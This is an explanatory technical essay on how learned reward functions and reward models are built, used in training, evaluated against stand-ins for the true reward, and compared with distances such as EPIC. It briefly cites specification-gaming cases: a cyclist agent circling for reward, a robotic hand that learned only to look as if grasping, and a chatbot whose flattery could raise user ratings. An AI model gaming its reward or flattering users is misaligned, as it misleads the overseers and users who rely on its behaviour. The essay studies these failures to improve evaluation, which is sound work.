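# Evaluating, comparing and interpreting learned reward functions

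## Learned reward functions and how they are used

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to behaviour, such as a move in a game, a robot's whole run, or a language model's answer. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase that number. Programmers can write the rule by hand when the task is a video game that keeps score, but they can't for many other tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A rule for such tasks would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anybody wanted.

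The usual solution is to learn the reward function from data about what people do or prefer. For language models, the learned reward function is normally a neural network, called a reward model, that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one score. Developers use reward models throughout the later stages of training, from data curation to reinforcement learning (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*).

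Any error in a learned reward function can pass into any system trained on it. Checking for errors is difficult because, outside artificial test environments, nobody has the true reward to compare it with. The true reward is the function that would express exactly what the designers intended.

### States, actions and returns

A toy problem from the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the basic terms. A bicycle is on a road with four places in a row and a goal beyond the last. Its current place is the *state*, and riding left or right is an *action*. A *transition* is one step, consisting of a state s, an action a, and the next state s′. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives −1 for each ride between neighbouring places and 100 for the final ride into the goal.

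A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, with a reward that arrives t steps from the start multiplied by γᵗ. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. Riding straight from the first place to the goal returns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97 without discounting (γ = 1) and about 70 with γ = 0.9. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. Here it always rides right. A policy's *regret* is the difference between the optimal expected return and its own. Without discounting, a policy that first goes right, back left and then right to the goal has a regret of 2.

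In a language model the policy is the model itself. The prompt plus the text so far is the state, and the next word-fragment, or token, is the action. Most reward models ignore the intermediate steps and score only the finished response, so the notation shrinks to r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. (Some score each step of a worked solution instead.)

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

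Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which observed behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified its main difficulty, which they called degeneracy: many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If the cyclist always rides right, a reward of 100 at the goal explains this, and so does a reward of 10. A reward of zero everywhere also explains it, since every policy is then optimal.

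Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward that most separates the demonstrated policy from its rivals. A later and widely used one, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, treats the demonstrator as somewhat noisy. In the form that Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give in their survey, the probability of seeing trajectory τ is

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

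where R(τ) is the total reward along τ, and Z adds up exp(R) over all possible trajectories so that the probabilities sum to one. Fitting means adjusting R until the demonstrations become as probable as possible. In small worlds an exact calculation of Z is feasible, and in larger ones it takes a sampling estimate.

The fitted reward may still differ from the demonstrator's own. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm's policy performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. This is enough for copying a skill, but it means that good behaviour from the policy is rather weak evidence that the learned reward is right.

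### Learning a reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to choose the better of two attempts than to demonstrate a good one or grade each on a scale. Christiano and colleagues therefore built their method on comparisons. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors could prefer one clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them. They took three to five seconds on average to answer, and a whole task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

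To turn such choices into a reward, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it for language models as

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The left side is the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂, given prompt x. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal scores, the probability is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if y₁ scores one point higher and 0.88 if it scores two points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. For video clips, r is the sum of the rewards at each step of the clip.

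Training then minimises the loss

L = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over the dataset, where y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. A pair that the model puts in the right order by one point adds 0.31 to the total before averaging. The same pair in the wrong order adds 1.31, so training pushes hardest on confident mistakes. The network itself is usually a copy of a language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number.

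The formula is a convenient model of human judgement with known defects. It implies that mistakes disappear as the gap in quality grows, but real raters make mistakes at some constant rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer. It also assumes that people judge a clip by adding up its rewards. Yu and colleagues report an alternative by Knox and others that may predict real preferences better, in which people judge how far each choice fell short of the best one available at that moment. Practice has changed little, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still treats the 2017 set-up as the standard framework.

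### What developers do with the result

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the language model's weights. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response becomes the answer. The gaps between scores and the order of the other responses don't affect the result. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with n = 16.

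Policy-gradient training goes further and changes the policy. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities over responses have drifted from π₀'s. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

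How tight is this leash? The exact solution of the objective is known:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) again making the probabilities sum to one. So a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/β). Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their PPO experiments, which makes that factor exp(20), or nearly 500 million. A real run only moves towards this solution and may stop far short of it, but the arithmetic suggests how much weight a single overrated response could gain.

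Developers also use reward models to filter data. In rejection sampling, a model writes several responses to each existing prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the highest-ranked ones become training examples for the next round of fine-tuning. If the reward model overrates a response, the harm comes later and is harder to see, because the model learns to imitate that response during fine-tuning.

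### When two reward functions count as the same

Two reward functions can assign different values in every case and still make the same behaviour optimal, so anyone comparing them needs to know which differences to ignore.

In the bicycle example, a designer might try to speed up learning by adding a bonus of 3 for each ride rightward between places. A ride right would then score 2 and a ride left would still score −1, so each round trip would gain 1 point. Without discounting, the best plan would be to keep riding back and forth and never arrive. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which this kind of failure occurred. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

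The repair is to charge for going back what the bonus paid for going forward. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add to every transition the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road and 9 at the goal, a ride right earns 2 points and a ride left loses 4. A lap now loses 2 points, as it did originally. The direct trip returns 106 instead of 97, and every other trip from the first place to the goal also gains 9.

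The general argument takes one line. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so after n steps the sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). With γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term goes to zero as n grows. The second depends only on the starting state, which no policy can influence. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

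Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this result and also a converse: any change other than shaping and positive linear rescaling may make the optimal policy worse in some environment. Rescaling is harmless because multiplying all rewards by a positive λ multiplies all returns by λ. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, combine the two into a definition. Reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *equivalent* if, for some λ > 0 and some bounded potential Φ,

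R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every transition. Equivalent functions have the same optimal policies whatever the starting states and whatever the laws of the environment, and a fair comparison has to strip out shaping and scale first, a step known as canonicalisation. Within one particular environment, more changes than these can be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set for each task.

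Reward models for language have their own version of this freedom. Add to every score an arbitrary amount f(x) that depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt:

[r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Adding a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss, because the term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. No number of such comparisons can therefore determine f(x). Rafailov and colleagues show that f(x) also leaves the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective unchanged, and they use this to train a policy directly on comparisons, with β log(π/π₀) as an implicit reward. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) relies on the same invariance.

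A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another does not mean that the first response is better, because preference comparisons do not determine the offset added to each prompt's scores. This matters for a data filter that keeps every response above a fixed score, but not for best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

Doubling all scores does not change any best-of-n choice, but it changes the probabilities the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and in KL-penalised training it has the same effect as halving β. Shaping cancels out of a comparison only when both trajectories start in the same state and run to an end, as *From r to Q* (2024) notes for token-level rewards. Two full responses to the same prompt meet this condition. The clips in the 2017 experiments generally started in different states and stopped midway, so shaping could change the predicted preferences.

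### Training a policy and watching it

The oldest way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and look at what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method (a rollout is a trajectory that the trained policy produces) and trace it to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues used it on tasks with a known reward by measuring how much of that reward the agent collected. For tasks without one, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, they presented videos of the attempts.

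The test is appealing because it measures behaviour, which is what people ultimately care about. But it often takes a lot of computation, and Gleave and colleagues point out that it can pass a bad reward function or fail a good one.

Judging a learned reward by the behaviour of a policy trained on it produces a false negative when the reward matches what the user wants but the learning algorithm fails to optimise it. The policy behaves badly, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the reward is bad. Yu and colleagues likewise warn that results depend on the choice of algorithm and on randomness in the environment. An evaluator who has an example of the intended behaviour can compare its return under the learned reward with the trained policy's return. If the example's return is higher, the optimiser failed to find the better behaviour, so optimisation is at least part of the problem.

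A false positive occurs when the learned reward is wrong but the test environment never exposes the fault. Suppose an agent can reach three outcomes, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward ranks them A, C, B. In testing, the agent goes to A, and its regret is zero. If the environment then changes so that A is out of reach, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Longer testing in the original environment would not have revealed the error, because the learned order of B and C never affected what the agent did there.

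A policy can pass evaluation even when its learned reward is faulty in the same environment. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) note that most evaluations test the policy that was trained while the reward was still being learned. They froze the finished reward, trained a new policy on it from scratch, and measured both policies by the known true reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training produced better original policies but worse new ones. They hypothesize that a skilled policy supplies mostly good clips for comparison, so the reward model learns little about the poor behaviour that every new policy starts with.

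In a second environment, two rooms joined by a doorway, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. With a single reward network, some new policies beat the originals, but almost as many did much worse, and a few earned close to nothing. The original policies had rarely visited the outer room, and the networks gave some states there falsely high scores. Averaging five networks removed the failures in this environment and made almost no difference to how the original policies performed. Both environments are simple, and the effect of longer training was not clear in the small grid worlds. Still, retraining from scratch takes little extra work for anyone already running the rollout test, and it reveals faults that do not show up with the first policy.

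## Choosing what to check against when the true reward is unknown

The retraining experiments relied on a simulator's known true reward. A public chatbot has no known true reward, so an evaluator has to pick a stand-in for what people intended, such as a larger reward model, a group of annotators, or a program that marks answers right or wrong.

Every stand-in for the true reward has errors. Most lower the score of a good reward model. Errors that the reward model shares are worse, because the two then agree and the test counts a mistake as a success.

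### Known rewards and gold reward models

A simulator with a programmed reward allows the cleanest check. The researcher generates demonstrations or comparisons from that reward, fits a new reward function to them, and compares the result with the original. Success shows that the learning method works when its assumptions hold, but it is little evidence of how well the method works with data from people. For example, if the simulated teacher chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula and the method assumes that formula, tests in the simulator won't reveal that real annotators behave differently.

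For language tasks, the usual substitute for the true reward comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how much quality a policy loses when it is optimised too hard against an imperfect reward model, but enough human labels would have cost too much. They instead treated the scores of an existing 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the *gold* reward model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the outputs with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold scores first rose and then fell.

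Researchers still use this design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) pairs a 70-billion-parameter Llama-family gold model with Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It varies the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, with and without label noise.

Gold labels are cheap and perfectly consistent, but the gold model that stands in for the true reward in these experiments is itself learned. If the people whose choices trained it tended to pick longer answers even when the extra length added nothing, the gold model learns to favour length, and the small model learns the same preference from its labels. A policy trained on the small model then writes increasingly long answers, and both models' scores rise even though readers would see no improvement.

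Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, and they give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also warn that correlation between reward models may stop the results from carrying over to real training. A falling gold score is therefore good evidence of a fault in the small model, but a steady score is only weak evidence that the small model has no fault. Taking the two models from different families, as in the 2026 experiments, removes one source of shared error, the common pretrained network, but the small model still learns from the gold model's labels.

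### Fresh comparisons, checkable answers, rubrics and users

The obvious alternative is to collect new human judgments. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models, and vote for one. The dataset has 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 people. A reward model that predicts these votes well agrees with a broad public on the questions those people ask. This test works only if voters can tell which answer is better. If a confident tone sways both the voters and the annotators who supplied the training data, checking against new votes will not reveal the problem.

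Frick and colleagues also built a test that doesn't depend on personal taste. They drew prompts from five sets of problems with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and coding, and sampled 32 responses to each prompt from the same language model. A program marked each response right or wrong. They dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, because lucky guesses and easy questions are of little use for evaluation. They assumed that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That seems fair for mathematics, but the test leaves out every task without a checkable answer.

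Even these checks are imperfect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that programs that grade mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests for code are always incomplete. A reward model that overrates bad reasoning when the final answer is correct would pass a check that ignores the steps.

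A rubric, meaning a written list of criteria, makes the reason for a preference explicit. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used criteria specific to each user. A language model wrote one response that followed the criteria and one that avoided them. For fit to the user, human annotators gave the responses that followed the criteria average scores of 4.84 to 4.93 out of 5, and the others 1.44 to 1.49. Both scored above 4.2 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The best reward model chose the response that followed the criteria 75.94% of the time in its best subject area.

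Part of the shortfall in that figure reflects missing information rather than poor judgement, because the reward models did not receive the user's profile in the main test. The best performer, Gemini-3-Flash, had also written the responses. This may be a coincidence, but the design can't rule out that it scored well because the responses satisfied the rubrics in its own way. More generally, a rubric test assumes that the rubric is complete, so it can't detect when a reward model overlooks something the rubric also omits.

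The last option is to train a policy, release it, and see whether users like it. Frick and colleagues also did this, training language models with different reward models and putting them on Chatbot Arena. This test is the closest to actual use and the most expensive. Users can also catch faults that outside judges miss. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. On the pairs where users had a strong preference, a language model judge agreed with them 59.6% of the time and ready-made reward models 58.8% on average. Both kinds of judge chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the users did.

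User satisfaction can be a misleading check because the system being rated may change what users want. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people partly form their preferences through interaction with adaptive technology. A chatbot that flatters its users might raise their ratings by changing what they expect. A reward model that also overrates flattery would then look accurate when checked against those ratings.

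### How wrong labels change an accuracy score

Most of these options end in a set of labelled comparisons and a single figure, preference accuracy, which is the share of comparisons where the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Shang and colleagues explain its popularity by the fact that it needs only labels and no access to the true reward. But some labels are wrong. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the reward model picks the better response, and e the share of labels that are wrong at random. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

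measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of them. A perfect model agrees with 75%, and one that guesses agrees with 50% however many labels are wrong. These errors therefore halve the difference in measured accuracy between two models without changing their order, so detecting the difference takes about four times as many comparisons.

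Label errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong, all because the labelers favored the more confident of two answers. A reward model with the same bias would score 100%, while a perfect one would score 75%. A score higher than random errors would allow is therefore a reason to suspect that the model has learned the labelers' bias.

### How often people agree

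Evaluators cannot observe the label error rate e directly, so they estimate it from how often people agree. Two labels that are each independently wrong with probability e agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An error rate of 25% gives 62.5% agreement.

The simplest case is one person judging the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when the first preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. An independent 20% error rate in each judgment would produce 68% agreement, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, but differences between people can't explain the inconsistency, because each person's second choice is compared only with their own first.

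Experts don't agree with one another much more often. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper bound for a model trained on the labels, and concludes that its model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap.

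A 71% agreement rate between experts doesn't determine the highest score a model could reach. Suppose every pair is equally hard and each expert errs about 17% of the time. Two experts would then agree on 71% of pairs, but a perfect model would match a single expert's label 83% of the time and the majority of three 92% of the time. If the experts instead always agreed on 43% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, two experts would still agree 71% of the time, but no model could exceed 71% on either measure. In both cases, all three experts would agree on about 57% of pairs, very close to the measured 57.8%, so distinguishing the two cases would take at least four labels per pair.

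High agreement among annotators isn't always reassuring either. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), better instructions raised the rate of unanimous judgements on whether an answer was correct from 61% to 75%, which looks like a real gain in clarity. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, requires two annotators to reach 90% agreement and to settle disputes by the guidelines, explicitly not by personal judgement. Labels made this way show whether a response meets the guidelines, so a reward model can predict them very well and still inherit any mistakes in the guidelines.

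Similar judges may also agree because they make similar mistakes. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while language models used as annotators agreed with one another on more than 90%. *TaP* treats the models' agreement with humans, about 80% or higher, as a sign of reliability. The models' higher agreement with one another adds little further evidence, since they may have learned the same errors from similar training text.

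Many papers correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa can mislead when nearly all labels are the same. *PairPref* (2026) gives a case where one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was 0 because chance alone would produce that much agreement. This is not evidence that they disagreed, because one cannot tell from these labels whether they would spot the same bad items.

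### When people disagree for a reason

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone were perfectly careful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean preference data, concludes that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal, and questions whether one reward model can cover them all. What does a reward model that gives a single score learn from such preferences?

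*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) addresses this problem for hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a few need the information badly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80% of users gain 1 point if the chatbot leaves the grant out, and 20% gain 10 points if it mentions it. Mentioning the grant is then worth 2 points on average, and leaving it out is worth 0.8. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, and comparisons don't record how much the choice matters to each person, so the reward model learns to prefer leaving it out.

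The result isn't always the majority's choice, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response wins against the others. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The majority prefers A, but the model ranks B first because B's Borda count is 0.7 and A's is 0.6.

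| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, even though 60% of people prefer A to B. Without C in the dataset, it would rank A first. The learned order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developers included.

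Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when the hidden influences are just noise, meaning they are independent and have the same distribution for every response, the learned order matches the order of average value, provided the distribution isn't too unusual. Outside such cases, no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. It is also unclear whether average value is the right target. Using it gives proper weight to the low-income students in the example, but it would also give extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences.

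An evaluator can at least check for hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a spread of possible scores for each response instead of one number. They computed r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. In half of their data, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The model trained only on the helpfulness half had an r² of 0.89, and the one trained only on the harmlessness half had 0.77. The model trained on both halves, with no labels to distinguish them, had 0.53. A second version of the method gave lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so a single value means little, but the drop is informative because it appeared in both versions.

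On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of the data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness half alone. But the harmlessness-only model judged helpfulness no better than chance, so discarding the helpfulness half wasn't a solution.

### Whether choices show what people intend

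A more basic objection is that even accurate, unanimous choices between responses aren't the same as intent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) develops this objection at length. An annotator who picks the response that better follows the instructions has judged how well it follows them, not what would be good for the user overall, and that judgement may not carry over to other contexts. Using a single score also means assuming that people can always rank two options, but someone torn between honesty and kindness may find neither better and still have to pick one. People's preferences also come from their values and reasons, and change as they learn or adapt to what is available.

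One example is a survey that asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories. Most say yes. Their answers are a good measure of enjoyment, but could be badly misleading about whether such a model should exist, all things considered.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 alignment papers and finds that most rely on preferences without defining values. It traces this reliance to the economic theory that choices reveal what people value.

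Defenders of preference data reply that in narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or solving homework problems, people usually do know how to trade cost against comfort or correctness against length, and a single score can represent those trade-offs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept this. For broader tasks, defenders propose using the preferences people would have if they were better informed, or excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that both proposals depend on an outside standard for deciding which preferences count.

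Harsanyi's 1955 theorem also provides a formal argument for combining preferences. It implies that if every person and the AI system satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the theorem most naturally concerns people's own welfare, while annotators usually answer a different question, such as which response is less toxic.

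The objection seems right about what labels mean, but labels can still be used for testing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves describe annotators' choices as data from which a machine can learn an approximate standard, such as harmlessness. On that view, high preference accuracy shows that a reward model predicts people's answers to the question they were asked. An evaluator should therefore report the exact instructions given to annotators along with the score, because a reward model that is accurate for "which response is more helpful?" may be inaccurate for "which response should the assistant give?"

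### Comparing rewards that were learned separately

An evaluator with no trustworthy stand-in for the true reward can still compare reward functions with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest training several with different methods or data and grouping the similar ones. They argue that larger groups are more likely to be correct, since several methods arrived at the same result. They add that inspecting one member closely could then give some assurance about the others in its group.

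The argument depends on the methods failing independently. If each of three methods has a 20% chance of some fault, and the chances are independent, all three will have it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If the fault comes from a dataset they all use, all three will have it 20% of the time, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look right. Changing the random seed or the size of the network does little to prevent shared faults. Using different annotators, different pretrained models, or a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons should do more, though faults common to people in general would remain. Disagreement between groups is easier to interpret, because if two reward functions rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong about that pair, unless neither response is better.

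## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Grouping learned rewards, or checking one against a simulator's programmed reward, requires a measure of how much two reward functions differ. This distance should be small when the two rewards lead to the same behaviour and large when they don't. Ideally, an evaluator can compute it without training a policy.

### Why subtraction fails

A small example shows the difficulty. There are two states, A and B, and one action, so four transitions are conceivable. The discount factor is 0.5, and the reward is 1 for entering B and 0 for entering A. Shaping this reward with a potential Φ that is 0 at A and 2 at B adds 0.5·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each transition. For comparison, the last column shows a reward that is 1 for entering A instead of B.

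| Transition | Enter B | Enter B, shaped | Enter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A to B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so the distance between the first two columns should be zero. But subtracting one from the other gives differences of 0, 1, −2 and −1, with a root mean square of 1.22. The same calculation for "enter B" and "enter A" gives 1, so this measure places the opposite reward closer than the shaped one.

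Subtracting one reward from another can also mislead because of scale. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that, for a reward R and a tiny number ε, the difference between εR and −εR is close to zero, although they rank policies in opposite orders.

Correlation solves the problem of scale. The Pearson correlation ρ between two lists of numbers is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they are exactly opposed. The *Pearson distance* turns this into

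D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for equivalent lists, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. For "enter B" and its shaped version, ρ is 0.71 and the distance is about 0.38. That is still too high for two rewards with the same optimal policies, because correlation ignores scale and constant shifts but not shaping.

### EPIC removes the shaping first

The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, is the method that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020 and believed to be the first to compare rewards quantitatively without training a policy. It rewrites both rewards in a canonical form and then takes the Pearson distance between the results. The canonical form is

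C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, U, S′) − R(s, U, S′) − γR(S, U, S′)]

where S, U and S′ are a state, an action and a next state, each drawn independently at random. In words, take the reward of the transition, add the discounted average reward for leaving the state it arrives in, subtract the average reward for leaving the state it starts from, and subtract the discounted average over everything.

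Shaping cancels out of this expression. Raising the potential of s lowers the transition's reward and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average. Raising the potential of s′ raises the transition's reward but lowers the average reward for leaving s′, which the formula adds. The last term removes constant shifts.

In the two-state example, with all distributions uniform, the shaped reward averages 1 for leaving A, −1 for leaving B, and 0 overall. Its canonical value for A to B is 2 + 0.5·(−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5, and its values for all four transitions are (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The unshaped reward averages 0.5 for leaving either state, so each of its values falls by 0.5, and its canonical form is also (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The EPIC distance between the shaped and unshaped rewards is therefore 0. The canonical form of "enter A" has every sign reversed,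 so its distance from "enter B" is 1.

Gleave and colleagues also tried two methods that are more obvious than EPIC. The first correlates the total returns of whole trajectories, which works if all trajectories start in the same state but can give almost any answer if they don't. The second takes all the rewards equivalent to one function and searches for the one nearest to the other function. They tested all three methods on a pair of equivalent rewards in PointMass, where an agent accelerates left or right along a line. Correlating returns gave a distance of 0.56 and the search gave 0.58, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. The search took 31 hours to produce the full set of distances, and EPIC took under two hours. A rougher EPIC estimate took 17 seconds.

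### The coverage distribution

To compute EPIC, an evaluator has to choose a *coverage distribution*, which sets the transitions to compare and the weight each gets. If the distribution never includes a state, the rewards there have no effect on the distance. Researchers often collect transitions by running a policy, such as one that acts at random, and take the averages in the canonical form over the states and actions in that sample.

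The canonical form pairs states with next states whether or not the environment allows a move between them. Gleave and colleagues intended this, since a move that is impossible in the test environment may become possible in use. They give the example of a three-by-three grid with two reward functions, Path and Cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends, the two have the same optimal policy, so a test based only on the trained agent's behaviour could find no difference. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a longer route, giving up a little reward to avoid the risk of falling. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, computed without simulating any slips.

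### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose a policy is optimal for the learned reward R₂ and the true reward is R₁. Gleave and colleagues proved that its regret, measured by R₁, is at most

16 · K · ‖R₁‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖ is the typical size of the true reward, its root mean square. K measures how well the coverage distribution fits. For every transition and every time step, K times the transition's weight in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at that time. If one of the policies relies on a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no finite K exists and the bound says nothing.

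The bound is loose even when coverage is good. Suppose the agent in the two-state example can choose its next state, and the coverage distribution gives each of the four possible moves a weight of ¼. The best policy for "enter B" stays in B at every step, so K is 4. The root mean square reward is 0.71, and the bound is about 91·D. But returns range only from 0 to 2, so regret can never exceed 2, and the bound adds information only if D is below about 0.022. Regret must approach zero as the distance does, but at the distances usually found between learned rewards, only experiments can provide evidence that EPIC predicts behaviour.

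A large distance doesn't imply a large regret. If the environment moves the agent to a random state regardless of the agent's action, all policies have the same return and the regret is zero for any pair of rewards. Gleave and colleagues conclude that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment.

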